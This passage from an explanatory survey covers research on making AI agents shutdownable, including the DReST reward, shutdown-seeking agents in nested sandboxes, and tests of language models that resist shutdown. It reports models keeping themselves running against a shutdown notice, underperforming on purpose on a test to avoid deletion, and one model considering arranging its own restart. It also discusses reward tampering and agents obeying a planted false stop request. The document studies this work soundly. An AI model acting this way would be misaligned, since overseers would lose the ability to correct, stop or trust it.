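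POST does not prevent an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley expects the agent to prefer copying itself, since that is easy and the copies would also be neutral. To make capable agents that are not neutral, it would probably have to train them, and people could watch for that.

### A reward that falls with repetition

Ordinary training rewards an agent for settling on the best length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function that discourages this, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same small grid many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. On the ith run, a coin of value c earns

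λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9
- a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length
- k is the number of lengths available
- m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length.

Suppose the agent has two runs, chooses one of two lengths for each, and always collects everything it can. The first run earns 1. The second earns 0.9^½ ≈ 0.95 if the agent repeats the length and 0.9^(−½) ≈ 1.05 if it changes. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember its earlier runs or tell which one it is in, so it can only choose a probability for each length. Always choosing the same length earns 1.95 in total, while choosing each length with probability ½ earns 2.00 on average.

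Thornley and colleagues measure the result in two ways. Neutrality, as a score, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness compares the agent with the best possible performance for whichever length it chose:

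Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in a run of length l) / (most coins possible in a run of length l)

They prove that any policy that maximises the DReST reward over more than one run has the highest possible score on both measures.

### Experiments on grids and language models

Thornley and colleagues first trained agents with a simple policy-gradient method that stores its policy in a table. In their main grid, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each.

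In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks and unfamiliar grids. They trained agents on 976 grids of up to five by five cells and tested them on 200 new ones, none of which was a copy, rotation or reflection of a training grid. They used two common algorithms, PPO and A2C. In Leike and colleagues' tests, an A2C agent had learned to disable its off switch.

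| Agent | Tested on | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, ordinary reward | Training grid | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| Table, DReST | Training grid | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| PPO, ordinary reward | New grids | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | New grids | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | New grids | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | New grids | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST networks were less useful than the ordinary networks on the training grids but, to the researchers' surprise, more useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

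In a large task, designers won't know m, the most an agent could achieve in a run of a given length. Thornley and colleagues therefore also trained agents without dividing by m, in a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth x. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every x they tried between 0.1 and 10. An agent that chooses one length 89 per cent of the time still scores 0.5. They argue that this is random enough, because an agent willing to choose between the lengths at random with unequal odds still has no good reason to give anything up to make the odds more unequal.

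Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times. In a further test, the model could reduce oversight by influencing a human overseer. A model trained with the ordinary reward did so in 91 per cent of cases. Cullen and colleagues' model did so in 47 per cent, about the same as if it had chosen at random between two options.

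A later post about the project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a better test of whether POST leads to Neutrality. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on choices between outcomes that were certain. They then gave the models 500 choices in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length. Qwen's average probability of delaying shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which delaying was the model's most likely choice fell from more than half to less than 1 per cent.

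A fully neutral agent would never delay shutdown in these cases, so the models had only partly learned Neutrality. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so was better for every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid delaying shutdown itself. The baseline was the models before any extra training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of DReST from that of fine-tuning with an ordinary reward.

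### The coins a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score doesn't reflect a large loss. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and a button extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins in the grid. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, but both agents get the maximum score for usefulness.

Suppose the short run offers 1 coin and the long run offers N. The ordinary agent collects N, while the DReST agent averages (N + 1)/2, or 50.5 coins when N is 100. The DReST agent chooses at random however large N is, so there is no limit to how many coins it can give up. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely.

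Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. They chose their measure because an agent that maximised total coins would have to prefer the longer run, and more advanced agents with that preference might resist shutdown. They also don't expect deployed agents to choose lengths at random. If Neutrality+ holds, an agent can make long-term plans without trying to ensure it runs for a long time.

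Thornley answers a similar comparison, in which someone refuses to pay to protect their car because they would rather have kept the money whether or not a window gets smashed. Refusing is a mistake only if they would rather pay and have an intact window than not pay and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between runs of different lengths.

That defends the agent's consistency, but the user may well prefer the longer run. Neutrality+ could even increase the loss in Thorstad's grid. If both lengths are possible whatever the agent does, and the button is slightly out of its way, the agent never presses it, instead of pressing it half the time. People could extend the run themselves to get the extra coins, but they would have to recognise when this is worthwhile. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure total performance in later experiments.

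The loss need not extend to other kinds of damage. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so if a car hits a robot, its run can still be as long as an undamaged robot's. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal after four steps. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 or 0, for an average of 2. If it waits one step for the traffic to clear, it earns 3, so it waits.

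### Agents that want to be off

In the first section's example, an agent arranged its own shutdown when being off was worth enough to it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed using this incentive on purpose, by giving an agent the goal of being shut down and having it do useful work as a means to that end. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a similar design in which the agent's primary goal is to shut down and its secondary goal is to be helpful. The agent works on the secondary goal while it is too weak to reach its off switch. If it becomes dangerously capable, it can reach the switch and turns itself off.

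Conitzer puts the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with the off switch just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Any ability that worries the designers should give the agent a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if they fear that the agent might gain unrestricted access to the web, they can create a website that shuts it down when it visits. If they fear manipulation, they can set puzzles about what other people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating someone.

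Conitzer argues that, in general, nobody can prove that adding this goal to an otherwise safe design is harmless, because an unexpectedly powerful agent might have been good for people if it had kept running. A proof would have to assume that people want to shut down any agent whose abilities make them uncomfortable.

The design creates an incentive to reach shutdown by harmful means. Thornley and colleagues warn that such an agent might behave badly so that people turn it off, or do serious harm so that nobody can turn it on again. Conitzer adds that it might create other powerful systems to check that it has really shut down. If the agent's only goal were to press the button, it might do so in a way that leaves it running, then gather resources to keep pressing. Conitzer suggests giving it the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, but this is difficult to specify precisely.

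The owners lose the agent's work each time it shuts itself down, so they may strengthen the inner sandbox until it no longer gives any warning. If the agent runs for years without escaping, people may come to depend on it, and it may then find a way to shut itself down.

### An agent that avoids the unfamiliar

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is wary of anything new, whether or not it involves shutdown. The agent is a variant of AIXI, which weighs all the environments that might explain what it has observed. Its real rewards are between 0 and 1, but it believes they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

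Suppose L is 100 and the agent's usual routine is worth 0.8. A new scheme would probably be worth 1, but the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it leads to a reward of −100. The scheme is then worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the agent keeps to its routine. If the agent thought the worst possible reward was 0, the scheme would be worth 0.99 and the agent would try it. If the agent expects its best plan to be worth −1 or less, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which can be a person or another program.

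The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times, to learn from what the mentor does. It therefore doesn't need to explore by trying everything itself, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter found dangerous in asymptotically optimal agents. The handovers slowly become rarer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mentor would still control about a fifth of the steps after a million steps, and about 3 per cent after a billion.

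Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The bound behind this result can take a very long time to become informative. With L = 100, it is weaker than the trivial limit on the agent's losses for at least the first 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but delays the guarantee.

The safety result is that the agent's own planning never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. A kind of event is simple if a short program could recognise it. If disabling the off switch is simple enough and no mentor has ever done it, the agent won't be the first. But if a mentor once disabled the switch for maintenance, the guarantee no longer covers that act.

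The agent now has an incentive to protect its familiar supply of rewards, which shutdown threatens. In the main version, missing rewards count as 0, so an agent used to rewards near 1 would still lose by being shut down. Ebtekar and Cohen also suggest a version in which missing rewards count as −L. If shutdown means the agent receives nothing more, as in Martin, Everitt and Hutter's model of death, it would then be the worst outcome the agent could imagine. The agent would have a strong reason to prevent it by any method its mentors had already used.

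## What shutdown tests on language-model agents show

Every agent in the formal models has a goal or a set of preferences that its designer can write down. A language-model agent is a large language model that can use tools, for example to run commands or edit files, and people give it tasks in ordinary words. It fits the formal models less easily because nobody can read a reward function off its weights. Researchers can still test whether it behaves as the formal models predict by giving it a task and telling it partway through to stop.

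### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran the best-known test of this kind, reported in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. They had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems, requesting one at a time. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next request would start a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

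An agent whose only goal was to finish the problems would also resist shutdown, because the task gave no value to being off. The results with added instructions are therefore more informative. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the message added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

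Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems. Developers put standing rules in the system prompt, which a model is supposed to rank above anything the user writes. Perez gives a peak resistance rate of 97 per cent, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

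### What the clearer instructions show

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored it more strictly, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. The model complied 7 per cent of the time with no instruction about shutdown, 84 per cent with a simple one, and in all 1,000 runs when the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. Thorstad notes that clarification removed the resistance in all three models the pair tested, even when the test revealed that a newer system would replace them. The models always complied if the order came after they had submitted their answers.

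If a model has no failures in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for that wording and that task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda infer that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, and that this explains their resistance to shutdown without any drive to survive. Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the resistance to the unfinished task, but conclude that it can be hard to eliminate in some leading systems. Thorstad replies that most of the difficulty came from one model out of thirteen.

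The two sides therefore largely agree on the cause but disagree about how worrying it is. The agent with the off switch in the first section needed no survival drive either. A model that keeps itself running to finish some maths problems fits the same pattern, and its goal comes from the prompt. But if people can change the model's priorities with a sentence, they have a remedy that the formal agent's designers lacked. This remedy works only if someone foresees the conflict, and Thornley sees the same limit in training agents to be averse to resisting shutdown.

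### Requests to stop during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) turned records of agents doing ordinary tasks into shutdown tests. They cut off each record at ten different points, added a request to stop, and asked a model to respond as if the work so far were its own. They used 50 records each from SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (conversations between developers and coding agents). With seven models and six versions of the request, this made 63,000 tests.

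A model may have a good reason to ignore a message telling it to stop, since an attacker could have written it. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature on the request. The models then failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, including some in which they planted a false request in a file or database that the model read during its task. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

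| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

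Gemini had a low failure rate without the check, but this is less impressive because it also stopped for most of the false requests (last column). Perez describes a deployed agent that shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Most of the formal models assume that only the operator can press the button, so they don't address this problem.

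Some detailed results fit the idea that models carry on in order to finish the task. In all three sets of records, models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which leaves nothing to finish. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a record to 1.2 per cent near the end. A reward maximiser could show this pattern too. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for completing the task is worth 0.12 when it is twenty steps away and 0.81 when it is two steps away.

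Terminal-Bench does not show the same rise. Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6 per cent early in the records to 2.9 per cent late in them, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious. Suspicion was the most common stated reason for carrying on in the Terminal-Bench tests, at 39 per cent of failures, while in 22 per cent the model put the task first. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In some of these, the model probably chose the wrong option by mistake, since in nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat failures classified by reason, it agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

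Thornley's theorems concern agents that prevent or cause a button press, but *ShutdownMod*, which Thornley co-wrote, tests only what happens after the press. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never pressing the button would get a perfect score. They also test only goals supplied in the prompt, so a model that had acquired a bad goal in training might behave differently.

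### Decisions about the agent itself

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts more pressure on the agent. A simulated person lets the agent decide something about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own error. Across fifteen models, the agents showed self-preservation in 26 per cent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 per cent of those the person did not get the outcome they needed. The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the *ShutdownMod* tests with a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to stop at most 1.1 per cent of the time. *SurvAIval* uses a broader measure, which includes protesting and then complying, and its scenarios are designed to encourage self-preservation. Even so, a low rate in one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

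Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that differed in who or what a decision would harm. In one, an agent taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. An agent pursuing only its assigned task would have no reason to do this. In another scenario, agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when that memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. Agents also protected an ordinary tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves.

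These look like separate motives, and they respond to different changes. When a restricted mode replaced permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had found no effect from the threat of replacement, but they had told the agent plainly that shutdown took priority, whereas in *SurvAIval* the person leaves the decision to the agent. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent, and a model playing a character that fears death could produce the same results.

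*Instrumental Choices* (2026) gives evidence closer to the formal models, in which agents respond to what an action achieves. It tested whether language-model agents would break a rule when doing so helped with their task. They rarely did, but making the forbidden shortcut more useful had a larger effect than raising the stakes or mentioning the agent's existence.

There are fewer reports from real use. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports OpenAI's disclosure that an internal model working as a research assistant considered arranging its own restart after reading that a system update would shut it down. The model dropped the idea and instead left handover notes and warned the researcher. Some of this preparation is useful, like a robot putting down its load before a scheduled shutdown. An OpenAI safety researcher said that the behaviour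 was not misaligned, but that preparing for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

### Where the formal models do and don't apply

Most of the formal models don't include verbal requests. In a basic MDP, a button press is just another event that changes future reward, and the agent has no reason to treat it as an instruction. Language models learn to follow instructions, so a request can change what they do. Thornley's First Theorem does not cover agents that value honouring requests. The robots modelled by Milli and colleagues are closer to language models, since they receive orders and weigh them against their own estimate of what a person wants.

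The results on safe interruptibility apply less directly to these tests. Developers train language models largely with policy-gradient methods, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether those methods are safely interruptible. Safe interruptibility is also a property of how an agent learns, whereas all these tests interrupt models that have finished training. To test it, researchers would have to train copies of a model with and without interruptions and compare what the copies learned.

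The theorems that predict shutdown avoidance apply to agents that maximise a reward or have stable preferences. Training a model with reward doesn't necessarily produce such an agent, because the model may repeat the kinds of behaviour that earned reward without representing the reward itself.

### Whether trained models seek reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure reward-seeking, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. It usually rewards what the developers want, so behaviour alone can't show whether a model is following the grader or the developers.

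The researchers train two copies of a model further, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how an AI behaves, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. Any large difference in how the copies behave suggests which party the original model tends to follow.

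They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
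| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did on 14 coding tests that measured only style, such as the choice of quotation marks. The change was much smaller in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, which makes it less likely that the late version had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

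The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 tested were not the one OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values reward for its own sake or seeks it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. The second kind of model would have a reason to resist changes to its goal, as Omohundro argued.

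Reward-seeking alone doesn't predict resistance to shutdown. A reward-seeking model has a reason to keep solving maths problems if it expects to be graded on correct answers, but a reason to stop if it expects to be graded on obedience. This could explain why small changes in wording had large effects on Schlatter and colleagues' results, though confusion about the instructions could too. Reward-seeking could also lead a model to pass a shutdown test because it recognised the test.

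Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Ratings averaged above 0.94 for tests built from benchmarks and 0.79 for tests built from developers' conversations, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. In *SurvAIval*, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered self-preservation only from 68 to 60 per cent.

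## Where these problems sit in lists of AI safety problems

Researchers and regulators often encounter interruption, self-modification and corrigibility in longer lists of AI safety problems. These lists classify the three differently, in large part because some group problems by what went wrong in the design and others by what people need to be able to do with the system. Several lists leave out at least one of the three.

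### Lists based on what went wrong

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to turn the discussion of accidents away from superintelligence and towards problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They describe five problems, with an office-cleaning robot as the example, and group them by the source of the trouble:

- The designers chose the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because its reward doesn't mention vases (side effects), or disables its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
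- The designers can't afford to check the objective often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask about every object (scalable oversight).
- The objective is right, but something goes wrong in learning. The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or uses habits from the office on a factory floor (distributional shift).

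None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about shutdown. Amodei and colleagues mention it under side effects, where they suggest CIRL as a way to keep a robot from blocking its off switch, and call shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right".

A crude penalty for side effects could make an agent harder to shut down. If the penalty grows with the difference between the world's present and starting states, the agent will resist changes made by anyone, as Amodei and colleagues point out, and that could include an operator's attempt to switch it off. A better penalty compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. Krakovna has compared whether two later penalties discourage an agent from disabling an off switch, which would increase its ability to achieve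 various goals. One does, because it penalises any change in that ability, while the other doesn't because by default it penalises only losses.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues made interruption a separate problem and sorted their list of safety problems with a formal test. The agent in each grid sees a reward function R, while a hidden performance function R* measures what the designers want. A problem is a specification problem if R and R* differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same. Safe interruptibility is a specification problem, along with side effects, errors in the reward function, and agents that behave differently when no supervisor is present. Self-modification is a robustness problem, along with distributional shift, adversaries and safe exploration. The list omits scalable oversight and interpretability because they were harder to turn into grids.

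According to Leike and colleagues, any agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, since a more robust agent would probably collect more reward. But an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function, which suggests that specification should be the higher priority. Their two grids fit this account, since drinking the whisky lowers the agent's reward while disabling the off switch raises it.

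Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, use a finer division. They draw a causal graph of how the agent gets its reward, then ask whether each part could already be wrong or misleading, and whether the agent could corrupt it. In the video game CoastRunners, for example, the designers' reward function was wrong, and an agent drove in a small circle collecting points instead of finishing the race. An agent that receives wireless updates could instead corrupt a good reward function by writing an update that always gives it the maximum reward. The same questions apply to a person who gives the rewards. A household robot might get full reward by threatening to break its owner's vinyl records, or by giving the owner a drug that makes them approve of everything.

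### Lists based on what people need to do

In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means making a system's behaviour match its operators' intentions, robustness means keeping the system within safe limits when conditions change, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. They put interruptibility under assurance, although "AI Safety Gridworlds", which Ortega had also worked on, had classed it as a specification problem. They put the creation of dangerous subagents under specification, whereas Soares and colleagues had made it part of corrigibility.

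The *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, adopted the three categories, as did CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The workshop does not list self-modification or corrigibility. It lists interruptibility under assurance, but describes the problem as an agent learning to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward, which is a problem with the agent's incentives.

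In their literature review, Everitt and colleagues found seven groups of problems that appear in several organisations' research agendas: value specification, reliability, corrigibility, security, safe learning, intelligibility and consequences for society. They place self-modification under reliability and connect safe interruptibility to corrigibility. They list subagents separately, among problems that have received less attention, and warn that subagents could create further subagents.

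They describe four approaches to corrigibility. Earlier sections covered three of them: making the agent indifferent to shutdown, having it plan as if no shutdown will happen (ignorance), and keeping it uncertain about its goal. The fourth, continuous testing, monitors the agent's behaviour on simulated ethics tests so that people can find a fault before it does much harm.

Indifference and ignorance overlap. The review cites Orseau and Armstrong's work as an example of indifference, but gives Q-learning, which they showed to be safely interruptible, as an example of ignorance. It also reports Armstrong's result that the two approaches are equivalent in a certain sense. Continuous testing helps people decide when to intervene, but unlike the other two approaches, it doesn't change the agent's incentives, so the agent may still resist.

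The review's other safety ideas include a "tripwire" based on Martin, Everitt and Hutter's theorem about negative rewards. An agent that receives only negative rewards may destroy itself once it is intelligent enough to work out how, so this could stop a superintelligent system that people are not yet ready for. The tripwire depends on the agent causing its own shutdown, which Soares and colleagues' third requirement rules out.

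The 2026 Singapore Consensus reflects more recent practice. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including researchers, AI developers and people from government institutes. Its main report covers risk assessment, development, control and society's resilience to failures. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, and Principle 8 is interruptibility. Under this principle, developers should build the controls, and the organisations that deploy an agent should decide when to use them. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

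The principle in the companion report closest to self-modification is Principle 7, runtime assurance, which deals with agents that have drifted from the state their developers tested, for instance because their memory has changed. It recommends saving earlier versions of the memory and using monitors that do not rely on the agent's own reports. Self-improving agents are among the gaps it leaves for future research. The main report treats resistance to shutdown as a possible early sign of loss of control.

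| Taxonomy | Interruption | Self-modification | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No separate problem; shutdown mentioned under side effects | No separate problem; closest to reward hacking | No separate problem |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Specification | Robustness | No separate problem |
| DeepMind's three categories, 2018, as listed by ICLR | Assurance | No entry | No entry |
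| Everitt and colleagues, 2018 | Connected to corrigibility | Reliability | A category of its own |
| Everitt and Hutter, 2018 | No separate category | Corruption of the reward function or policy | Depends on how the agent plans for changes to itself |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Principle 8, a requirement on the whole system | Partly covered by Principle 7; self-improvement left open | No separate principle; shutdown resistance assessed as a loss-of-control risk |

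### Whether self-modification is a failure of specification or robustness

The classification depends partly on what the agent changes. When the agent in the whisky grid drinks, its exploration rate rises but its reward function R stays the same. R still agrees with the performance function R*, so this is a robustness problem by Leike and colleagues' test.

The chess agent that resets its utility function to 1 is harder to classify, because the test assumes that the reward function stays fixed and so doesn't specify whether to use the original or the new one. After the change, the agent gives itself 1 per step, while its careless play is worth only 0.1 to its designers. This is a specification problem if we compare the new function with R*, since the two differ. If we use the original function, it still agrees with R* and the agent is performing badly, which makes this a robustness problem.

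Everitt and Hutter accept two descriptions of an agent that starts with the right goal but ignores the possibility that its goal will change. We can call it incompetent, because it fails to protect what it values, or misaligned, because its choices show that it is indifferent to losing its goal. They call an agent's lack of interest in staying aligned "meta-misalignment".

Their "self-corruption aware" agent plans like the realistic agent from the section on self-modification, and their "unaware" agent plans like the ignorant one. An unaware agent won't resist designers who want to make it aware, but an aware agent will resist being made unaware. Designers who are unsure which they need can therefore start with an unaware agent and switch later. However, an unaware agent has no reason to improve its own software or hardware, since it doesn't expect the improvements to benefit its future policy.

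The choice of category matters because the remedies differ. If an agent harms itself because it can't predict the effects of a modification, a better model may help. But if the agent measures utility by its altered goal, as the hedonistic chess agent does, a better model may only help it find the damaging command sooner.

This also limits the claim that agents have an incentive to fix robustness problems. Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic agent's guarantee rests on assumptions that common designs may not meet. Model-free agents, which learn the values of actions without a model of the world, don't evaluate future outcomes by their current goal. Off-policy agents such as Q-learning don't predict how a modification would affect their future policy. An agent that learns its reward function may learn one that favours the modification.

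Rainbow with a Sarsa update is model-free, yet it learned to avoid the whisky because each episode started afresh and it could experience the consequences many times. An agent that permanently replaces its goal may not get another attempt.

The broad survey *AI Alignment* (2023) avoids part of the dispute by using larger categories. It places most failures under reward hacking or under goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere. Reward tampering is then a special case of reward hacking. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' later paper on reward tampering distinguishes changing a reward function from exploiting a mistake in it. This distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy, because current-reward-function optimisation addresses only the first problem.

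Even with the finer categories, papers can classify the same behavior differently. In Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, the car that uses a GPS bug to appear to have arrived is an example of a badly specified observation function. In the later paper that replaced the report, the same behavior is an example of tampering with the inputs to the reward function.

Most of these lists that include distributional shift count it as a robustness problem, but the researcher Richard Ngo has argued that keeping the same goal in a new setting should count as a specification problem. The CoinRun agent's behavior supports this view, since it still played competently in the new setting but pursued the wrong goal.

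### Whether shutdown depends on incentives or engineering

If interruption is a specification problem, designers need to give the agent a better objective. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from people that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad, then apply that lesson to their grid without further help. People who classify interruption under assurance instead need a switch that works even when the agent's objective is wrong. Ngo preferred the 2018 division to the earlier one partly because it separates the properties people want in an AI from ways of limiting the damage if the AI lacks them.

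The Singapore Consensus recognises that a capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals, but it mainly proposes putting the controls out of the agent's reach. It reports that regulators have taken a similar approach. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them, for instance with a stop button. Singapore's guidance for one type of agent recommends running kill switches on a separate layer that the agent can't alter.

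This approach gives operators more choices than the single button in most formal models. They can slow an agent down, cut off some of its tools, redirect it or stop it completely. The companion report also describes grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. For example, if someone stops an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, half the records may be left in each database. The operators would then also need a way to restore the original arrangement, which a proof that the agent is willing to stop does not provide.

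However, putting the switch out of an agent's reach does not remove the agent's reasons to avoid shutdown. The agent might still persuade its operators that nothing is wrong or create a subagent on another system. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It explicitly excludes agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals, the case for which Soares and colleagues largely developed corrigibility. The report also leaves the retirement of agents, including how to stop their subagents, to future work.

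Incentives and engineering can support each other. The off-switch agent in the first section valued disabling the switch at 9 and leaving it alone at 5.5. A lock would have to lower the value of disabling the switch by at least 3.5 to remove the agent's reason to tamper. If the agent were indifferent to shutdown, any reduction would be enough. The lock also provides some protection if the designers made a mistake in the indifference method, as Carey argued when recommending a small, separately verified shutdown module.

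### What a formal definition adds

Under its assumptions, we can use Orseau and Armstrong's definition to check whether a particular agent is safely interruptible, which a list heading such as "interruptibility" doesn't tell us. Q-learning meets the definition, but ordinary Sarsa does not. The definition can also expose weaknesses in a test. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden score for the off-switch grid only approximates the definition, because it ignores interrupted episodes. An agent that knew an interruption was certain could behave badly beforehand without lowering its score.

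Formal work can also connect problems that a list presents separately. The gridworlds list puts interruption and self-modification in different halves, but the same feature of Q-learning that helps an agent ignore the off switch also leads it to drink the whisky.

Everitt and Hutter also define misalignment itself, as the average size of the difference between the agent's utility and the human's over the histories that the agent's behaviour could produce. Once both utility functions are on a suitable common scale, it follows that

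human's expected utility ≥ agent's expected utility − misalignment

This is because the difference between two averages can't be larger than the average size of the differences. If the agent expects a utility of 3, correctly predicts the results of its actions, and has a misalignment of 1, the human can expect at least 2. If the misalignment is 5, the guarantee falls to −2, though the human may still do much better. Everitt and Hutter thought that most AI systems in 2018 had badly aligned reward functions but were useful anyway, because their limited intelligence and physical restrictions kept them from pursuing those functions to extremes.

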